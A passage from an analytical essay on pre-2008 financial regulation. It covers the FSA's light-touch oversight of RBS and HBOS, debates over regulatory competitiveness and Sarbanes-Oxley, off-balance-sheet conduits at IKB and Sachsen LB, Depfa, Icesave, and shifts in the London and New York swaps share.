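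RBS won with a bid financed mostly by debt, having barely examined what it was buying. The FSA knew of the bid from April but never analysed in detail how it would affect RBS's capital and funding. On 25 October 2007, days after the deal closed, the FSA sent RBS a letter granting it a regulatory dividend.

The FSA's supervision of HBOS was in some ways worse, because it had seen the danger. In January 2004 it warned HBOS about its unusually fast growth, its commercial property lending and its need for stable funding, and raised its required capital ratio from 9 to 9.5 per cent. The FCA and PRA judged this a reasonable early description of the risks that later caused the bank to fail. But accountants then found that HBOS's risk management was generally working well, and the FSA lowered the ratio back to 9 per cent in December. By June 2006 all but one of the seven people on the wider supervision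 team had left. About two of the remaining full-time posts on HBOS dealt with insurance and joint ventures, leaving perhaps four people for the bank.

HBOS's chief executive, James Crosby, sat on the FSA's board from January 2004. The inquiry found no evidence that he influenced the supervision of his bank, and the board did not take decisions about individual firms. Only one of the 61 major topics on the board's agenda between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the safety of banks.

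The FSA fell far short of its own standards only at Northern Rock. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione, the FSA's board maintained that even there, acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. That was probably true of supervision as the FSA then practised it. FSA staff met RBS 511 times in less than four years, counting unscheduled meetings, without establishing whether the bank could survive a bad year.

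The losses fell mainly on shareholders and taxpayers. The British government put £45.5 billion into RBS and had recovered about £35 billion when it sold its last shares in May 2025.

### How much the politicians mattered

Ministers publicly told the FSA that they wanted light regulation. In May 2005 Brown launched a plan to reduce regulation, promising "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that the FSA's heavy-handed approach was holding back innovation and business. In June 2006 Ed Balls, Brown's junior minister for the City, promised to protect Britain's "light-touch, risk-based regulatory regime".

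The FSA's chairman wrote back to Blair and pointed out, to show how restrained his agency was, that it had only six people supervising HSBC, then Britain's biggest bank. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. In 2011 the FSA described that level of staffing as severely deficient.

Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that his predecessors had worked within a mistaken philosophy of regulation. He said that all the political pressure had been towards asking, "can't you make your regulation a bit more light touch?" (*UK*, on the law blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2009). *FSA boss pledges 'revolution' as he rejects light-touch policy* (Farrell, 2009) reported from the hearing that both main parties had shared this attitude. Turner later told Prospect that the pressure came from prime ministers and chancellors,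 who believed that a light touch would make the City bigger and bring in jobs and taxes (*Adair Turner*).

Turner had not run the FSA before the crisis, so he was not defending his own decisions, but his agency was in disgrace, which gave him a good reason to blame politicians. The House of Commons Treasury Committee found his account plausible but replied that the FSA was independent by law and "did not need permission from politicians" to do its job.

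The best evidence that competitiveness arguments influenced the FSA concerns liquidity, since speeches alone do not show that it would otherwise have been stricter. No international liquidity standard existed before the crisis, and Britain's own rules were poor. Some FSA directors and heads of department raised concerns about those rules. According to the FCA and PRA, however, top executives did not want to go beyond international standards because they feared accusations of "gold-plating", the City's term for adding national requirements on top of what other countries demand. The FSA declined to fix the weakness, which mattered a great deal because Northern Rock, HBOS and RBS all depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets.

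The two inquiry reports also argue that if the FSA had proposed higher capital requirements or limits on banks' growth before mid-2007, people would have complained that it was harming London's competitiveness. This seems very likely, but it was never tested, because the FSA's leaders made no such proposal and for the most part did not think one was needed.

### Faith in markets

The FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009) attributes light supervision more to the regulator's beliefs than to political pressure. The FSA had assumed that markets mostly correct themselves, that bank managers understand their own risks better than any official can, and that investors will punish a reckless bank. Prices at the time seemed to support these assumptions. The cost of insuring banks' debts against default fell to roughly a record low around June 2007, weeks before the crisis began. It should have been rising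 if lenders to banks had seen the danger.

Regulators in many countries shared these beliefs. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund suggested that new ways of spreading credit risk had made the financial system more resilient. The FSA was also busy with other work. It had made the fair treatment of customers its priority after scandals over mortgages, pensions and an insurer's near-collapse, and most of its banking specialists were preparing for the Basel II capital rules.

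The review's account of the crisis begins with China and other high-saving countries, which put huge sums into government bonds and so pushed interest rates down. An investor could earn more than 3 per cent a year above inflation on safe British government bonds in 1990, but less than 2 per cent in the years before the crisis. Investors therefore looked for slightly higher returns, and banks offered them by packaging mortgages into securities. The FSA had no control over Chinese savings rates, but it could have limited how much British banks borrowed to take part in this market.

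Turner also compared Britain with other countries. A single American agency kept more than 30 examiners inside a bank the size of Citibank, and other agencies sent more. A large British bank would get 10 to 20 supervisors even after the expansion that followed Northern Rock, with none permanently on site. Citigroup still needed a rescue. Canada supervised its banks with relatively few people and they came through the crisis well, perhaps because of its leverage limit and strict mortgage rules. Spain's intensive supervision looked successful when Turner wrote, but many Spanish savings banks later failed, and Spain needed European money to rescue them in 2012.

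These comparisons make it hard to blame the crisis on London's small teams, but they suggest that a country should not combine light supervision with thin capital. Turner told Prospect that a regulator can watch banks less closely if it requires plenty of capital and liquidity, but has to supervise them intensely if it lets them operate with little of either. Before 2007, Britain let its banks operate with little capital and liquidity and hardly supervised them.

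Some of the political pressure also had little to do with foreign competition. Turner thought that if the FSA had tried to restrain mortgage lending in 2004, people would have accused it of denying ordinary families a home. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, made the more general point that a bank making record profits could have asked the regulator to prove that the bank's risks would end badly, and that the regulator could not have done so.

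The competitiveness argument and the faith in markets also supported each other. If banks are already safe, a stricter rule has no benefit, and even a small risk of losing business is enough to reject it. The competitiveness argument probably had little independent influence on most of what the FSA did, because its leaders would have left banks alone anyway. The argument had more influence on liquidity, where some senior officials doubted that banks were safe, and probably on staffing, where it gave the FSA a reason to boast about having a tiny team.

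### New York's report on London

Bloomberg and Schumer hired the consulting firm McKinsey to write their City of New York report, *Sustaining New York's and the US' Global Financial Services Leadership*. McKinsey interviewed more than 50 chief executives and other business leaders, and surveyed over 30 more chief executives, as well as more than 275 senior executives online. It also talked to investor, labour and consumer groups. It admitted that it had worked quickly and had not attempted a full economic analysis.

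The report is good evidence of what financial executives thought about New York and London, but weaker evidence of why business was moving. Executives know which office wins a deal, but their firms pay to comply with regulation, so they would like less of it. The Treasury had faced the same problem in 1998 with swap dealers, who knew their market but also wanted less regulation.

London and the rest of Europe were catching up with the United States. In 2005 investment banking and trading brought in $109 billion in the United States and $98 billion in Europe. McKinsey accepted that some of this was inevitable, because European and Asian markets were growing from a smaller base and were increasingly able to serve large companies at home. But it attributed a good part of it to American policy. It forecast that without reform, the United States would lose another 4 to 7 per cent of the market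 over five years, with as many as 60,000 jobs at stake. In their introduction, Bloomberg and Schumer called it a "chilling fact" that New York would no longer be the world's financial capital in ten years if nothing changed.

Nobody can test the five-year forecast fairly, because the crisis began a few months later. The ten-year forecast looks wrong, because New York still ranked first or second in the usual surveys of financial centres in 2017, even though the United States had passed much stricter financial laws in 2010.

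Executives liked London for its regulator, the FSA. Bloomberg and Schumer described American regulation as "a thicket of complicated rules" and contrasted it with Britain's reliance on a few broad principles. The City of New York report also found London's regulators more "amenable and collaborative" towards new derivatives. This view was common in January 2007. It was based on what the FSA cost firms, since the banks it supervised had not yet been through a crisis.

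On derivatives, the report quoted one business leader's warning that the United States was "running the risk of being marginalized". Europe earned 56 per cent of the world's $52 billion in derivatives revenue, and at least 60 per cent of the revenue from interest-rate and currency contracts. Congress had exempted most swaps from regulation six years earlier, partly to keep them in the country. In 1998 Congressman Bentsen had suggested that legal certainty would end bankers' warnings about business going abroad, but by 2007 they had that certainty and were making such warnings again.

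The new complaint was about other rules, including immigration law, which made it harder to hire foreign mathematicians in New York, and the way regulators calculated capital requirements. Suppose a customer owes a bank $100 million on one swap, and the bank owes the same customer $90 million on another. If the bank can offset the two, it needs capital for $10 million. Otherwise it may need capital for $100 million. The FSA had been more willing than American regulators to allow this. The difference affects banks' costs, and if the offset is legally sound, a sensible regulator should allow it regardless of what London does.

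McKinsey was less persuasive on bank capital. It objected that American plans for Basel II would make American banks hold more capital than their foreign rivals, and urged regulators to avoid this disadvantage. If regulators had fully followed that advice, American banks could have entered the crisis with less capital than they did.

The report acknowledged that if business left New York, American banks would still earn the money through their large London offices, but the city would lose jobs and tax revenue. That was good reason for a mayor and a senator to worry, but little reason for a national bank regulator to loosen its rules.

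### The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a group of business leaders and academics, had made a similar case a few weeks earlier, with the public support of the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, who had run Goldman Sachs until that summer. Its *Interim Report* (2006) focused on companies that held their initial public offerings outside their home country. The share of the money they raised through American exchanges had fallen from half in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2005.

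The committee put much of the blame on lawsuits and on Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That section requires a company's managers to assess the controls that keep its accounts accurate, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor check them. The SEC had expected this to cost the average company about $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor. In a 2005 survey by an association of finance executives, companies put the first-year cost at more than $4 million on average. These were mostly large companies reporting their own costs, but the SEC's estimate was still clearly far too low.

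American regulators acted on several of these complaints in 2007. The SEC told managers to concentrate on the controls that mattered most, and the body that oversees auditors replaced its detailed standard with a shorter one. The SEC also made it easier for foreign companies to leave American markets and stopped requiring those using international accounting standards to recalculate their results under American ones.

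The competitiveness argument probably sped up these changes. But domestic companies had complained just as loudly about Section 404, and they were not threatening to move to London. The SEC kept the requirement and made it cheaper to meet. If investors got nearly the same protection for less money, this was the useful kind of regulatory competition that Ringe and other supporters have in mind.

### Did Sarbanes-Oxley drive listings away?

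Listings are a good test of the relocation claim because a foreign company can avoid Sarbanes-Oxley by listing its shares elsewhere. But a fall in listings after 2002 is not enough to show that the law caused it, because the committee's starting point, 2000, was the peak of the dot-com boom, when companies from all over the world wanted to sell shares in New York.

Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance professor and a member of the committee, made the case against the law in *Is the U.S. Capital Market Losing Its Competitive Edge?* (2007). He argued that a change in the kinds of companies going public could not explain such a large fall. Investors had also long paid more for foreign companies with American listings than for similar companies without one. Zingales found that this premium shrank after 2002, especially for companies from countries that already protected shareholders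 well, as one would expect if the law added costs and gave those companies little that they lacked. But he also thought that foreign stock markets had improved a lot, which would have drawn companies away from New York even without the law.

Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz reached a different conclusion in *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?* (2009). They studied foreign listings in New York and London from 1990 to 2005 and found that listings had also been falling on London's main market, where Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply. Listings declined in both cities because fewer foreign companies had the characteristics, such as size and growth, that usually lead to a listing abroad. After allowing for this, they found no shortfall in American listings that they could attribute to the law.

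They also found a premium for an American listing in every year, with no significant fall over time, and no premium in any year for a listing on London's main market. They attribute the American premium to strict law, which makes it harder for managers to cheat shareholders, so investors will pay more for the shares. On this view, strict rules help New York attract listings. The argument resembles Winter's defence of competition between American states, and like his, it does not apply to bank regulation, where taxpayers may bear the losses.

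Doidge and colleagues have the stronger evidence on large companies, because they compared New York with London and controlled more thoroughly for differences between companies. Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan, in *Regulation and Bonding* (2008), examined foreign companies that listed in the United States or Britain between 1995 and 2006. They found that large companies' preferences did not change after Sarbanes-Oxley, but small companies became less likely to choose Nasdaq over London's Alternative Investment Market, a lightly regulated exchange for young companies. A fixed cost of a million dollars or more is trivial for a multinational but may be prohibitive for a company worth $50 million.

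So Sarbanes-Oxley did push some small companies towards London, but it was probably not the main cause of New York's lost listings. Since then, companies have often moved from London to New York. The building materials company CRH moved its main listing in 2023, and the gambling company Flutter followed in 2024. Shareholders of the payments company Wise voted in 2025 to do the same. These companies wanted access to more investors, and apparently thought that was worth the cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley, which still applied to them in New York.

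### Britain brings the objective back

When Parliament abolished the FSA after the crisis, it also dropped the duty to consider Britain's competitive position. A stronger version of the duty returned in 2023. The FSA's successors must now, so far as reasonably possible, advance the competitiveness of the British economy, "including in particular the financial services sector", and its growth in the medium to long term. This objective is secondary to the regulators' main duties, according to the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Competitiveness and growth objective*.

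Nearly 60 people, mostly academics, had signed an open letter against the plan in May 2022, including Joseph Stiglitz and the former business secretary Vince Cable (Graham 2022, *Post-Brexit financial ‘competitiveness’ could spark race to the bottom*). They accepted that competition could lead firms to offer cheaper and better services, but warned that it could also lead regulators to weaken money-laundering rules or let firms take risks at taxpayers' expense, and that other countries would respond in kind. The letter quoted Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who had said of the earlier attempt that "it didn't end well, for anyone". The signatories also thought that favouring finance would help London and hurt poorer regions.

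The letter claimed that the FSA's focus on competitiveness had helped to cause the crisis. The inquiries into RBS and HBOS support this up to a point, but they give at least as much weight to faith in markets and to weak global capital rules. The FSA also operated under a much weaker legal duty than the one proposed in 2022. The main influence on it was what ministers said in speeches, and they could have said the same things without a competitiveness clause in the law.

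The government's case rested largely on Brexit. British regulators were taking over many rules that the European Union had written, and ministers wanted them to consider the economy as well as safety when they rewrote those rules. The Treasury pointed out that financial regulators in other centres, such as Singapore, also had a duty to develop the industry. It argued that a secondary objective could never justify sacrificing the safety of banks. Britain also had safeguards it had lacked in 2006, including much higher capital requirements and regulators clearly responsible for keeping banks sound.

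The law requires regulators to pursue competitiveness "subject to aligning with relevant international standards". This condition should stop Britain from going below a common minimum standard such as Basel III, but it offers no protection where no standard exists, as with liquidity before 2008. It may also encourage regulators to treat the international minimum as the most they can ask for, roughly as the FSA's executives did.

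The regulators have loosened several rules since then. They abolished the cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, and in July 2024 they let listed companies make most large acquisitions without a shareholder vote. They also postponed the final Basel rules. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, told the City in November 2024 that some of the changes after the crisis had gone too far. In December 2025 a separate Bank of England committee cut its estimate of the capital British banks need from about 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

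It is hard to know how much of this the objective caused. Ministers had already decided to abolish the bonus cap before the law passed, and the Basel delay had more to do with uncertainty about American plans. A House of Lords committee complained in *Growing Pains* (2025) that the regulators were still too averse to risk and imposed too many costs on firms.

The measures are also too recent to judge whether they are safe, since the objective took effect only in August 2023. The FSA had held its full powers for almost six years when Northern Rock failed. Less than five months before the run on the bank, Britain's public spending watchdog praised the FSA as a regulator that other countries increasingly wanted to copy.

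## Offshore vehicles and small banking centres before the crash

In the summer of 2007, a few weeks before the run on Northern Rock, the German authorities had to rescue IKB, a Düsseldorf bank that lent to medium-sized companies, and Sachsen LB, the state bank of Saxony, based in Leipzig. Both had promised financial support to companies in places such as Jersey and Dublin that held American mortgage securities, and neither could afford to provide it.

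### How a conduit worked

A conduit is a company that a bank sets up to hold loans or securities off its own balance sheet. It usually has no staff, and a charitable trust often owns its shares, so the bank does not formally own it. The conduit buys assets that are repaid over several years and funds them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on those assets and mostly repayable within 30 days. When the paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted very safe investments, so the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

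Suppose a bank has $5 billion of business loans. Under Basel I it must hold $400 million of capital against them. If it moves the loans to a conduit and promises to repay the conduit's commercial paper whatever happens, which is a credit guarantee, it still needs $400 million. A promise to repay the paper unless the loans are in default is a liquidity guarantee, for which American regulators required no capital before 2004 and $40 million afterwards.

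The exception for default gave the bank almost no protection. Contracts usually defined default by an event that was slow to occur, such as a credit rating falling below investment grade. Investors whose paper fell due within weeks could see trouble coming and refuse to renew it long before that happened, and the bank had to repay them in full. If the loans lost 5 per cent of their value, the bank lost $250 million and had only $40 million of capital to absorb the loss.

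The business was profitable only because of this exemption. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, estimate that conduits earned their sponsors about 0.1 per cent of assets a year, or $5 million in this example, and that holding full capital would have cost an extra 0.4 per cent, or $20 million. The bank would therefore have lost $15 million a year with full capital, but it made about $3 million by holding a tenth of that amount.

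### Who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues collected data on almost every conduit from reports by the rating agency Moody's. In January 2007 there were 301 conduits, with $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Conduits sponsored by commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, accounted for 74 per cent of it. The conduits had four kinds of guarantee, including a weaker kind for structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which also issued longer-term debt that no bank guaranteed.

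| Guarantee | When the sponsor had to pay | US capital charge before 2004 | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | Full | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | Unless the assets were in default | None | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As above, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | None | 19% | 7.4% |
| SIV | Similar to liquidity, but other debt had no guarantee | None | 7% | 16.6% |

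To test whether banks wanted to save capital, Acharya and colleagues studied 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. Credit guarantees protected investors about equally well but saved no capital. If banks had simply liked the investments, the same pattern should have appeared with credit guarantees, but it did not. Banks gave few credit guarantees, which makes this comparison less conclusive, but the timing also suggests that banks wanted to save capital.

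Conduits stopped growing in 2001, when American accounting officials began reviewing them after the collapse of Enron. In July 2004 bank regulators made the low capital charge permanent. Commercial banks' paper that carried liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

American banks also had to get round their leverage limit. They sold an outside investor a small slice of each conduit's debt that would absorb the conduit's expected losses, and accounting rules then let them leave it off their books. Citibank reorganised two conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way and kept less than $1 billion of the assets on its balance sheet, though it still had to cover almost all the loss in a bad year.

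On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held American mortgage securities, which alarmed buyers of commercial paper. By December they had cut their holdings of commercial paper issued by conduits from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. They lost very little, because conduits accounting for 97.5 per cent of the paper met every repayment through the end of 2008.

If the conduits' assets lost between 5 and 15 per cent of their value, the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and the outside investors $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The sponsors, mostly banks, bore about 97.5 per cent of the losses. The totals are rough because nobody published the assets' actual losses. The sponsors' share is more reliable because it depends on which investors were repaid, and the study counted a conduit as in default wherever it could not confirm repayment.

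### IKB

IKB's conduit was Rhineland Funding, a Delaware company that bought its assets through companies in Jersey. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 October 2008 on State aid measure C 10/08* (2009), IKB had promised Rhineland €8.1 billion of credit and carried another €1.2 billion of risk through a related structure called Havenrock. *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, Yale New Bagehot's case study of the rescue, reports that German regulators did not make IKB hold any capital against possible losses at Rhineland. IKB later described the Havenrock risk as "almost undetectable" because it appeared on page 92 of a 400-page prospectus (*German banks take on $520 million in IKB losses*).

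On Friday 27 July 2007, another German bank told BaFin, the German financial supervisor, that it was withdrawing its credit line from IKB. BaFin threatened to close IKB unless others took over IKB's promises to Rhineland. By the end of the weekend, KfW, a state-owned development bank that held 38 per cent of IKB, had agreed to take them over. Germany's banking associations agreed to bear 30 per cent of the expected losses, up to €1 billion. Moody's (2007) then confirmed its top rating for Rhineland's paper because KfW had replaced IKB as the source of emergency credit.

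In the financial year before the rescue, IKB's portfolio investments, on and off its balance sheet, totalled €18.3 billion and earned an operating profit of €11.3 million. By August 2008, realised and expected losses on them had reached about €10.3 billion. Yale New Bagehot's *Germany* puts the total cost to German taxpayers at €9.6 billion. KfW sold its stake in IKB, by then 91 per cent, to the American investment firm Lone Star for €137 million.

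### Sachsen LB

Sachsen LB was even more exposed for its size. Its Dublin subsidiary managed the conduit Ormond Quay, which in August 2007 needed up to €17.1 billion that it could no longer borrow. The whole bank had €880 million of its own capital, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 June 2008 on State aid C 9/08* (2009).

*Landesbank Sachsen Girozentrale* (2009), a report by Saxony's audit court, the Sächsischer Rechnungshof, explains how the state became liable for losses in Dublin. The parent bank in Leipzig covered losses on Ormond Quay's portfolio up to 4 per cent of its value, and the Dublin subsidiary covered any losses beyond that. The parent had also promised that the subsidiary would always be able to pay its debts, and Saxony guaranteed the parent's debts. Saxon taxpayers could therefore have to cover a loss on a mortgage security held in Dublin without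 any further decision by the state. The bank's credit committee had approved enough support to let Ormond Quay grow to €43 billion, nearly three times Saxony's annual budget.

The state guarantee made the business possible by letting Sachsen LB borrow cheaply. The European Commission had made Germany end such guarantees for new debt from July 2005. In The Irish Times' *Blame for German bank collapse lies a lot closer to home*, a Saxon official said that the state banks rushed to borrow before the deadline and then did not know what to do with the money. Sachsen LB put much of it into securities. From 2002 to 2006, its capital-markets business produced an average of 82 per cent of its operating profit. BaFin had warned that the strategy would work only if markets never seized up, but the bank kept expanding it.

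In August 2007 a group of other public-sector banks promised to buy up to €17.1 billion of Ormond Quay's paper. LBBW, the state bank of Baden-Württemberg, bought Sachsen LB for €328 million after Saxony agreed to cover up to €2.75 billion of losses. The guarantee was equal to a fifth of Saxony's annual budget, according to DW's *EU Approves State Bailout of Germany's SachsenLB Bank* (2008).

By January 2018 Saxony had paid out about €1.86 billion under the guarantee (Sächsisches Staatsministerium der Finanzen, *Verkauf von ehemaligem Sachsen-LB-Portfolio*, 2018). The audit court had also counted a loss of at least €364 million on the money Saxony and its savings banks' holding company had invested in the bank. The two sums total about €2.2 billion, while Sachsen LB had brought its public owners only about €250 million in taxes and profits over 15 years.

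According to the minutes of a June 1999 board meeting, the bank chose Dublin for its low taxes, educated staff, lower costs than London and closeness to the English-speaking financial world. The minutes do not mention weak regulation, though a board would be unlikely to record that as a reason. A Saxon official told The Irish Times that the state banks had deliberately sought out weak regulation. Ireland's central bank said that its regulator did not supervise the type of business Ormond Quay did (The Irish Times' *Unregulated Dublin fund caused near collapse of bank*).

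A study commissioned by prosecutors in Leipzig blamed the German managers, who had pushed the Dublin business to grow and done little to limit its risks. The study does not clear the Irish regulators, because the prosecutors had no authority over them and were building a case against former directors of the bank, but the promises that ruined the bank did need approval in Leipzig.

### Ireland and Depfa

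In 1987 the Irish government created the International Financial Services Centre in Dublin's docklands to attract foreign finance. Firms there paid only 10 per cent corporation tax. From 2003 the law also gave the central bank and its regulatory arm the task of promoting the financial industry they supervised.

Depfa, a German bank that lent to governments, moved its head office to Dublin in 2002. Unlike the Caribbean branches of the 1970s, this was a real relocation, and it made Ireland responsible for supervising a bank that financed many of its long-term loans with short-term borrowing.

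In October 2007 the Munich lender Hypo Real Estate bought Depfa for more than €5 billion. BaFin now had a reason to worry about Depfa, but German law gave it little power over the group's holding company, and the Irish regulator still supervised Depfa. When lending between banks dried up after Lehman's bankruptcy, Depfa could not renew its borrowing. The German government and German banks arranged €35 billion of support in September 2008 and raised it to €50 billion a week later. Germany nationalised the group in 2009, put in nearly €10 billion of capital, and guaranteed more than €100 billion of its debt.

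Ireland had received the jobs and the tax revenue, while Germany paid for the rescue, much as in the game between two financial centres. But Depfa might have run much the same risks if it had stayed in Germany, because there was no international liquidity standard and banks needed almost no capital for loans to rich-country governments.

The Irish inquiries focused on Irish-owned banks, which cost the country far more. Patrick Honohan, the governor of the central bank, reported in 2010 that supervisors had been too deferential to these banks. He said the regulator had shelved a plan to make directors certify that their firms were following the rules, partly because of worries about competitiveness. This is fairly direct evidence that the competitiveness argument weakened supervision, though the certificates would probably not have stopped the property lending that brought the banks down.

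Klaus Regling and Max Watson, in a second report that year, called the crisis in crucial ways "home-made". Irish banks had financed a property boom with ordinary loans, and their losses had little to do with the vehicles in the docklands. The Irish state put about €64 billion into these banks. In 2011 Peter Nyberg's commission put much of the blame on herd behaviour and groupthink.

### Iceland and Icesave

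Iceland had finished privatising its three large banks, Landsbanki, Kaupthing and Glitnir, by 2003. Because Iceland was part of the European single market, they could open branches across the European Union while Iceland's small supervisor remained responsible for their soundness. When the banks collapsed in October 2008, their assets were roughly nine times the country's annual output.

Icelandic politicians had wanted the country's three big banks to grow. In 2006 a government committee led by Kaupthing's chairman recommended making Iceland an international financial centre. The coalition that took office in 2007 said it wanted financial firms to keep their headquarters in the country as they expanded. Iceland would have been safer if one of the banks had left, since it could not rescue all three.

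Iceland's parliamentary Special Investigation Commission reported in April 2010 that the banks had grown twentyfold in seven years and that the supervisor had not kept up. About a quarter of the banks' capital depended on loans they had made to buyers of their own shares, so that capital would disappear when they needed it. The commission thought the authorities would have had to act by 2006 to prevent the collapse without heavy losses. It found that three ministers, three central bank governors and the head of the supervisor had been negligent.

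Landsbanki opened Icesave, an online savings business, in Britain in October 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. It ran both operations through branches, so Icelandic officials supervised Landsbanki's capital, while the British and Dutch authorities had limited powers, mainly over the branches' liquidity. An Icelandic guarantee fund was supposed to cover the first €20,887 of each saver's deposit, but it held only a small fraction of what this would cost. By October 2008 Icesave had taken about £4.5 billion from some 300,000 British savers and €1.7 billion from Dutch savers.

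During 2008 the FSA pressed Landsbanki to move the British accounts into a subsidiary, which would have had its own capital and come under full British supervision. The bank failed before this happened. A subsidiary would have made it clearer who was responsible, but it might not have been safer. Kaupthing took British deposits through a subsidiary supervised by the FSA, which failed in the same week.

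The British and Dutch governments compensated their savers and asked Iceland for reimbursement. Icelandic voters rejected the proposed terms in 2010 and 2011, and in January 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that the Icelandic state did not have to cover the guarantee fund's shortfall. Landsbanki's administrators covered the deposits from the bank's remaining assets and made the last payment in January 2016. The banks' bondholders and other lenders, many of them foreign, bore most of the losses.

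### What international bodies had tried

Governments had worried about offshore centres well before the crash. In May 2000 the Financial Stability Forum, which brought together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, sorted 42 centres into three groups, based largely on what other supervisors thought of each centre's oversight and cooperation. Dublin and Jersey were in the best group and the Cayman Islands in the worst. Iceland was not on the list. The forum's working group had concluded that offshore centres did not appear to have been a major cause of systemic crises so far.

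The International Monetary Fund (IMF) then began assessing the centres that agreed to take part. It found that they met international standards better, on average, than the other countries it had examined. But these assessments mainly covered how well local supervisors oversaw the banks, insurers and investment firms they licensed. A conduit was usually none of these, so a centre could do well in an assessment and still host a company like Ormond Quay. The IMF also misjudged ordinary banks. In 2006 it thought Irish banks were well placed to cope with a downturn.

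The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was more concerned with tax. In a 1998 report on harmful tax competition, it criticised places that combined very low taxes with secrecy, and in 2000 it named 35 tax havens. The small states objected that they had no vote in the OECD and that it treated them more harshly than members such as Switzerland and Luxembourg, which had refused to endorse the report. Supporters of low taxes said the high-tax governments behind the campaign were acting as a cartel.

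In May 2001 the American Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, said the United States would not support efforts to dictate other countries' tax rates. The OECD then concentrated on getting governments to exchange taxpayer information. Sharing information could help catch tax evaders, but it would not have made IKB hold more capital.

### How much location mattered

Defenders of offshore centres say they offer tax neutrality and legal certainty. Suppose a German and a Japanese investor each own half of a fund that earns €10 million. If the fund is taxed at 20 per cent where it is registered, it pays €2 million before either investor pays tax at home. If it is registered in the Cayman Islands, it pays no tax there, and each investor owes tax only at home. This arrangement is sensible if the investors declare the income.

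The legal argument is that investors want a company whose assets the sponsoring bank's creditors cannot claim if the bank goes bankrupt, and a court that will enforce the agreed order of repayment. Jersey and the Cayman Islands offered both.

The largest failures, such as Lehman, AIG and RBS, were onshore companies, as defenders also point out. But an onshore bank can fail because of an offshore vehicle, as IKB did.

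Spain and Portugal provide better evidence on conduits. Their banks could set up companies in Dublin or Jersey as easily as German banks could, but their supervisors required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet. Acharya and colleagues found that Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have had other reasons, but this is what one would expect if conduits lost money when banks had to hold full capital against the assets. American banks ran many of their conduits through Delaware companies, so they did not need an offshore centre to avoid the capital rule.

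A conduit's location mainly affected its taxes and legal costs. The larger problem was that home supervisors did not count banks' promises to conduits as risks. Germany could have required full capital for the guarantees to Rhineland and Ormond Quay without any help from Jersey or Dublin. Its banks would have complained that French and British rivals faced no such requirement, but under capital requirements like Spain's, they would have been giving up a business that earned very little and could bankrupt them.

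Location mattered more for Depfa and Landsbanki, because a bank's home country supervised it. Germany could not set capital rules for Depfa, an Irish bank, and Britain could not set them for Landsbanki, an Icelandic one. A market-access rule might have helped in Landsbanki's case, for example by requiring foreign banks to take British savings only through a separately capitalised local subsidiary. European law prevented Britain from imposing such a rule, because it let banks from any country in the single market open branches in the others.

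## Where swaps trading went after 2000 and after 2010

The United States had more freedom to regulate cross-border business than Britain had with Landsbanki, and it applied some of its post-crisis swaps rules to American banks' trades in London. Congress had exempted most swaps from regulation in December 2000 and reversed that decision in 2010, so the swaps market provides two tests of the relocation claim. If rules largely decide where dealers trade, the American share of the market should have risen after 2000 and fallen after 2010.

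### The British and American shares since 1995

Every three years, in April, central banks ask dealers how much they trade in over-the-counter derivatives, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) adds up the answers. The table covers single-currency interest rate contracts, most of which are swaps. The shares for 1998 to 2007 come from BIS's *OTC interest rate derivatives turnover in April 2013* (2013), and the later ones come from BIS (2025), which includes revisions. The 1995 shares are calculated from turnover figures in an older BIS report, and only 26 countries took part in that year's survey.

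| April | UK share of turnover (%) | US share of turnover (%) | Dollar contracts, share of world turnover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 28.2 | 15.2 | 27 |
| 1998 | 35.8 | 17.0 | 27 |
| 2001 | 35.2 | 17.1 | 31 |
| 2004 | 42.3 | 23.9 | 34 |
| 2007 | 44.0 | 24.2 | 32 |
| 2010 | 46.6 | 24.2 | 32 |
| 2013 | 49.9 | 23.2 | 28 |
| 2016 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 51 |
| 2019 | 50.6 | 32.5 | 51 |
| 2022 | 42.9 | 30.7 | 46 |
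| 2025 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 31 |

The British and American columns use the same basis throughout. A trade between a London dealer and a New York dealer counts once in each country. The dollar column includes such a trade only once in the world total, so it is a guide to the mix of currencies, and its figures don't add up with those in the other columns.

The survey assigns a trade to the country where the salesperson sits, even if the bank books the contract somewhere else. That makes it a good test of whether people and customers' orders moved, but it can miss a purely legal move. It is also imprecise, as the BIS first put Britain's 2022 share at 46 per cent and later revised it to 43.

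### After the exemption

The April 1998 survey closed a week before the CFTC's concept release alarmed dealers, and the April 2001 survey came four months after Congress settled the matter in their favour. The American share was 17 per cent in both, so any large loss of business in between had been reversed by April 2001. The United States may still have lost a little business, because dollar contracts became a larger part of the market over those three years, which might have been expected to raise the American share.

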